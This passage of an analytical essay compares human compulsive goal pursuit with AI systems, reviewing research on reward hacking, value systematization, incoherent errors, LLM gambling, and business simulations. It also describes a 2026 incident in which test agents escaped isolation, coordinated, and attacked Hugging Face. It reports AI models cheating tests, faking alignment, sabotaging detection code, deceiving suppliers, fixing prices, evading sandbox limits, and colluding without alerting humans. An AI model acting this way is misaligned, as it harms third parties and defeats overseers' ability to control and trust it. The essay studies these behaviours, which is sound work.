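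Byrnes also listed results that would trouble him. For example, he would "definitely feel confused" if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. This makes his view testable, though companies have little commercial reason to give up pretraining. He accepts that people show it is probably possible to pursue consequences without being ruthless, but he says nobody yet knows how to build a machine that can do so.

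### Amodei on human-like motives

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal." He argues that they inherit a vast range of human-like motivations, or personas, from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal.

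He doesn't conclude that the models are safe, because a model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or develop a paranoid character. But these are recognizably human failures, and he believes developers can detect and correct them.

Some critics said that Amodei had attacked a position nobody holds, which *On the Adolescence of Technology* denies. Others answered that gathering power helps with almost any goal, whatever the agent's psychology, so a system that does it will tend to beat one that doesn't. A defender of Amodei can reply that an agent can understand a plan without being moved to follow it. A programmer may agree that ruling the world would help her finish her software, and then go back to writing code. This describes the usual behaviour of current models well, but competition between developers could still favour systems that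 gather power.

Having many motives is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the same actions can serve all of them, as they may have for Stalin. Amodei's argument would be more reassuring if a model's motives usually conflicted when it had a chance to gain power.

### From many values to one

Even a model that starts with many motives might not keep them. In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Scientists did this with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. He thinks an agent doing this with values trades off simplicity against conservatism, meaning loyalty to the values it already has.

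His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Other people extend their concern for family and neighbours to a much wider circle, or turn a childhood love of winning games into a desire for great achievements. Such changes can turn a value into something valued only for its results. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian and start lying whenever lying is useful. This resembles Ellison's account of how Bankman-Fried thought about rules.

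Ngo worries that a model might do the same. If it had learned to value curiosity, access to more tools and saving up resources, it might recast all three as gaining power over the world. Human morality and cooperation with other AI systems could also merge into benevolence. The model might not change its behaviour at once, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election, so the change in its values would be hard to notice.

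He gives reasons for doubt himself. People systematize their moral views much more than their other preferences. For example, hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a single principle. He also expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people, because they have more room to store complicated values. He describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. A model that valued resources in general and was then trained only on tasks involving money might end up valuing just money. Anorexia looks more like this process, since a wish to be admired or in control can narrow into a wish to weigh less.

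One objection in the discussion is that value systematization in people seems to come from deliberate moral philosophy, which is very different from adjusting a model's parameters. It is also unclear why a mind that cares about three things would give them up for a fourth that only summarizes them. The mind could use the summary as a quick guide and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals are often too vague to check against. A person who values both honesty and kindness has no settled way to choose when they conflict, or even to decide what counts as a lie, and a broader principle gives them a way to do both.

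Another reader noted that the habit of systematizing is strongest among educated people in Western countries, who may have picked it up from science. The same reader pointed out that experts often move away from simple rules. Chess players' rules, for example, become more detailed and gain exceptions as the players improve. If training makes models experts in this way, their values could also become more complicated with practice. Ngo agrees that his theory is speculative. Among the seven human cases, only Bankman-Fried clearly fits it.

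### When cheating on tests spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. This information came either in extra training documents or in the model's instructions. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

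The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

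The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The rewards and the cheating were the same, so the reward signal alone can't explain why the misconduct spread. A more likely explanation is that human text links cheating with dishonest people, and a model that cheats against instructions takes on their other traits. Amodei describes the result in much the same way. Whether an act counted as cheating also mattered to the Canadian athletes who would accept a deadly drug but not an illegal one.

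Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

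These experiments show that training a model on one narrow behaviour can change its conduct broadly. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because MacDiarmid's team chose the vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. They also provide little evidence that reward hacking creates a maximizer. The model that cheated against instructions picked up various bad habits, while the one that had permission cheated almost every time but otherwise behaved fairly well. The second model is more like Schüll's gamblers, who pursued one thing relentlessly at the machine but could be decent people away from it.

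### Consistent and scattered mistakes

A maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele and colleagues split error into bias (consistent error) and variance (scatter) with the formula

error = bias² + variance,

so incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose a model makes four attempts to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
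|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 8, 12, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 10, 14, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The researchers used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tests. They gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be because harder questions need longer reasoning. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were still much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

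Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Size reduced bias faster than variance, so the larger models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced the variance. In the last row of the table, averaging four attempts at a time would cut the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 20%. A system that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt.

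Critics dispute how much these results show about goals. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that in the Gemma 3 family of models, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. It also objects that the small models in the bowl experiment failed because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The Hot Mess paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence." *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments fit other explanations unrelated to the models being tested. The models are also dated, since Anthropic notes that the team did the research in the summer of 2025.

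*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests that a model's errors may be scattered because it loses track of its instructions during a long task, fails to look for information it needs, or has bad values in that situation. The author predicts that the first cause is the most common and proposes testing for it by repeating the instructions just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. Without such tests, scattered errors can hide a consistent goal, much as Dave's treatment of his family looked inconsistent although he wanted heroin the whole time.

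The study also left out the condition that matters most for reward hacking, a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. Bias can come from this mismatch or from a model's failure to meet its objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that bias from the mismatch was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve wherever the objective is a poor one. MacDiarmid's team chose tasks with that flaw. A model that cheats in more than 99% of its attempts varies very little, and nearly all of its error, measured against what the programmers wanted, would be bias.

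## Whether AI deployment reproduces these conditions

A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, but its instructions and surroundings change from one job to the next. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. Its user may give it a single goal and let it set its own targets along the way. It may also work with other agents that go along with its plans, and face few checks on the means it uses. Training alone mostly doesn't create these last two conditions.

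### Models that choose their own stakes and goals

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Two were open models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose internal activity researchers can examine. The other four were commercial: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the last two being small OpenAI models. Each game started with $100. A spin won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a player lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet and did best to stop immediately. The researchers fixed the stake at $10 in half of the games and let the model choose any stake from $5 to $100 in the other half. They also tried every combination of five additions to the instructions, one of which told the model to set its own target and another to maximize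 its reward. Each model played 3,200 games.

The researchers don't claim that the models crave anything. They measure whether the betting resembles the clinical signs of pathological gambling, using three indicators based on the share of its balance that a model stakes in each round:

- Betting aggression is the average share.
- Loss chasing is the average proportional rise in the share after a loss, with falls counted as zero.
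- Extreme betting is the fraction of rounds in which the model stakes at least half its balance.

Suppose a player stakes $10 of $100 and loses, stakes $18 of the remaining $90 and loses again, then stakes $36 of $72. The stakes are 10%, 20% and 50% of the balance, so betting aggression, the average share, is 27%. The share rose by 100% after the first loss and 150% after the second, so loss chasing, the average rise, is 125%. One round in three counts as extreme betting. A player who always stakes $10 also scores a little on loss chasing, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. In the experiment, the share rose by 58% after a single loss when the model chose the stake, and by 10% when the stake was fixed, which is about what the shrinking balance alone would produce.

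Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own stakes. The rates ranged from 0 to 3% with fixed stakes and from 5 to 72% with chosen ones. Some of this could come from larger bets, since one $100 bet can end a game, so the researchers gave LLaMA its freedoms one at a time:

| Who sets the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 1.0 |
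| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 |

The average stake fell from $68 in the first version to $31 in the last two, so large bets can't explain the bankruptcies. LLaMA went bankrupt by choosing a new stake after each loss and continuing to play. Part of the gap arises because it declined to bet in 39% of the games with a fixed $70 stake.

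A second experiment tested the effect of goals. In each round, a model could leave with its money or choose one of three investments, all of which lost money on average. In the runs with LLaMA and Gemma, the least risky investment paid 1.8 times the stake half of the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake one time in ten. Models went bankrupt in about 19% of games, whether or not they were instructed to maximize their reward. When they were instructed to set their own goal, the rate rose to about 36%. These models also chose the riskiest investment more often, although it had no better average return than the least risky one.

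Models also changed their goals during play, as people with anorexia change their target weights. They raised their target in 48–50% of games when the instructions told them to set one, compared with 11–17% otherwise. Part of this difference arises because a model without a target can't raise one. Counting only goals that a model stated outright gives a rate close to zero without the instruction and 25–37% with it.

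A target does harm in a losing game because it gives the model a reason not to leave. Suppose a model has a balance B and plays until it either reaches a target T or goes broke. Its average final balance can't exceed B, so the probability p of reaching the target satisfies

p × T ≤ B, which gives p ≤ B/T.

A model that starts with $100 and aims for $200 therefore has at most a 50% chance of success. In one game, GPT-4o-mini already had $200 and set a new target of at least $500, as a buffer for later rounds. If it had kept playing until it reached $500 or ran out of money, it would have had at least a 60% chance of losing everything.

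The models may also have been following instructions. They were told to make decisions based on the target, and a model aiming for $150 in such a game can't stop short of it and still follow that instruction. With $66 left, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 by the end. Both a gambler trying to get even and an obedient assistant would reason this way. An instruction to maximize reward, by contrast, leaves a model free to conclude that stopping is best, although it did lead to more bankruptcies in the slot-machine game.

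Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was the best choice. When the models chose their own stakes, the share of games ending in bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for LLaMA.

The experiment used small or older models playing with simulated money, and their results varied widely. The instruction to set a goal roughly tripled GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate in the investment game, from 16% to 50%, but left Gemma's at 11%. This is good evidence that the wording of a task can change how much risk a model takes, though weak evidence about what a stronger model would do with a company's money.

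### Models that run a business

Profit is a common goal for agents, and several tests have used it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine for months, and its score is the cash and stock it holds at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and on average it beat the one person tested, who worked at the task for five hours. But results varied greatly between runs, and even the top models sometimes failed to sell a single item. In one run, Claude mistook a routine daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A model that fails like this has lost track of its goal rather than pursued it too hard.

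In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude was told to make a profit, but it usually put pleasing customers first. It gave discounts to customers who asked, sold some goods below cost and lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, behaved very differently when given a stronger instruction, to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance after a year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that in an updated version of the simulation, the model earned more than earlier models but also lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send, and persuaded rival AI-run machines to fix prices. Anthropic wrote in its own safety report that the model was more willing than its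 predecessors to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue one narrow objective.

Andon Labs thought the model had probably realized it was in a simulation. People bluff in poker without being liars elsewhere, so the model's behavior there may not show much about how it treats real customers. The phrase "whatever it takes" also appears to give permission as well as set a goal. In the experiments by MacDiarmid's team, telling a model that cheating was acceptable changed its other behavior. Andon Labs could measure the effect of the wording by running Opus 4.6 many times with a milder instruction to make a profit.

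*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the task larger, with one agent managing 20 vending machines at five types of site for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock, so instructing an agent to pursue one goal doesn't make it good at pursuing it. The ranking of the agents also changed when the researchers divided each one's returns by its running cost, which a real profit maximizer would have to count.

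### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents did harm outside a simulation while pursuing a goal that nobody had meant to be dangerous. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a known flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

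OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

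The trouble started with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they tried to learn how the grader worked.

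METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
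| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels carefully. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report.

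The check that worried the agents did not exist. By METR's account, they could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they had already worked out. Hugging Face was only a means to an end for them. One agent, which had been assigning work to many others, hoped the company's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection, but its run ended soon afterward, so it may just have run out of time.

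Agents shared discoveries freely, though an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others. METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some agents ended their runs early to gather information for the group. One of them had a large budget left but thought it had already spoiled its chances, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others described such help as altruistic. The fighters at Kudilah also gave up a great deal for their comrades, but these agents may have been following a habit from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

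The group also weakened objections. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but few held back for that reason. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Reece (2026), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's report, thought that working together had almost convinced the agents they could solve tasks that were impossible alone. Agents on the board could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it could email a researcher to request private data, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged it malicious. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

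Checks on the agents were weak, partly because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from attacking computer systems. It did this to measure the models' full ability. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as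 unsafe, but this is its own assessment.

Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and some of them turned to OpenAI's own systems instead. Neither satisfaction nor a change of mind stopped the agents. Customers and police likewise stopped Bankman-Fried from outside.

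### The model or the situation

Most of the soldiers addicted in Vietnam stopped using heroin regularly when they came home, which shows how much their surroundings mattered. Patients who gambled while taking dopamine drugs usually recovered once the drug had stopped acting on their brains, even though the same casinos were still nearby. The agents' persistence could likewise depend on the situation OpenAI put them in or on something in the models.

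The best evidence that the agents' situation contributed to the cheating is that their discussions centered on the hardest tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% of tasks in the test. A hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one, since (0.93/0.22) ÷ (0.07/0.78) ≈ 47. Hard tasks also give agents more to discuss, so this doesn't prove that difficulty caused the cheating. But an agent with an impossible task had nothing else to do, somewhat like a rat whose only lever delivers cocaine, and its instructions offered no credit for reporting that the task was broken.

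There is also evidence that the model mattered. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work," and reports that the company also trained it to collaborate with other agents. The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran on each model. Agents on the research model were 19 times as likely to be involved if OpenAI launched equal numbers on both models, but no more likely if 95% of all the agents ran on the research model. OpenAI kept some of the figures about these runs out of METR's report.

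According to OpenAI's report, as Reece quotes it, the agents rarely gave up, and some pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. The extra reasoning apparently went into new ways of reaching the same goal, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more scattered when models reasoned for longer.

Training can also carry the effects of a past situation into a model's later behaviour. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. If that access helped them finish training tasks, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for it, and the model would have brought that habit to the July tests. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to specific training runs and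 find out whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had gone rogue. The problem is therefore not limited to one company's models, but the companies train their models in similar ways, so this doesn't settle whether the behaviour comes from the model or its situation.

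Developers can separate the two explanations by experiment, because they can run identical copies of a model in different situations. Suppose they trained one version of a model for persistence and left another alone, gave each both solvable and impossible tasks, and counted how many agents attacked outside systems. The figures here are invented:

| | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
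| Ordinary version | 0.1% | 1% |
| Persistent version | 0.5% | 10% |

In this example, impossible tasks multiply the attack rate by 10 to 20, and persistence training multiplies it by 5 to 10. Neither produces many attacks alone. A company that tested the persistent version only on solvable tasks would see one attack in 200 runs.

In a small comparison in the slot-machine study, bankruptcy rates depended on both the betting rules and the model. One LLaMA model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and in 85% when it could choose again each round. When six models all played under identical rules, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

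Lee and colleagues also altered the internal activity of two of the models, LLaMA and Gemma. They measured how each model's activity differed between bold and cautious bets, then added that difference while the model chose a stake. Both models bet more. When the researchers removed that component from the models' activity, the share of the balance that the models staked fell by about four to five percentage points. The game and the instructions stayed the same, so the change in betting came from inside the models, as it seems to in patients who take a dopamine drug.

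Outside researchers can't yet run such comparisons on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access to it.
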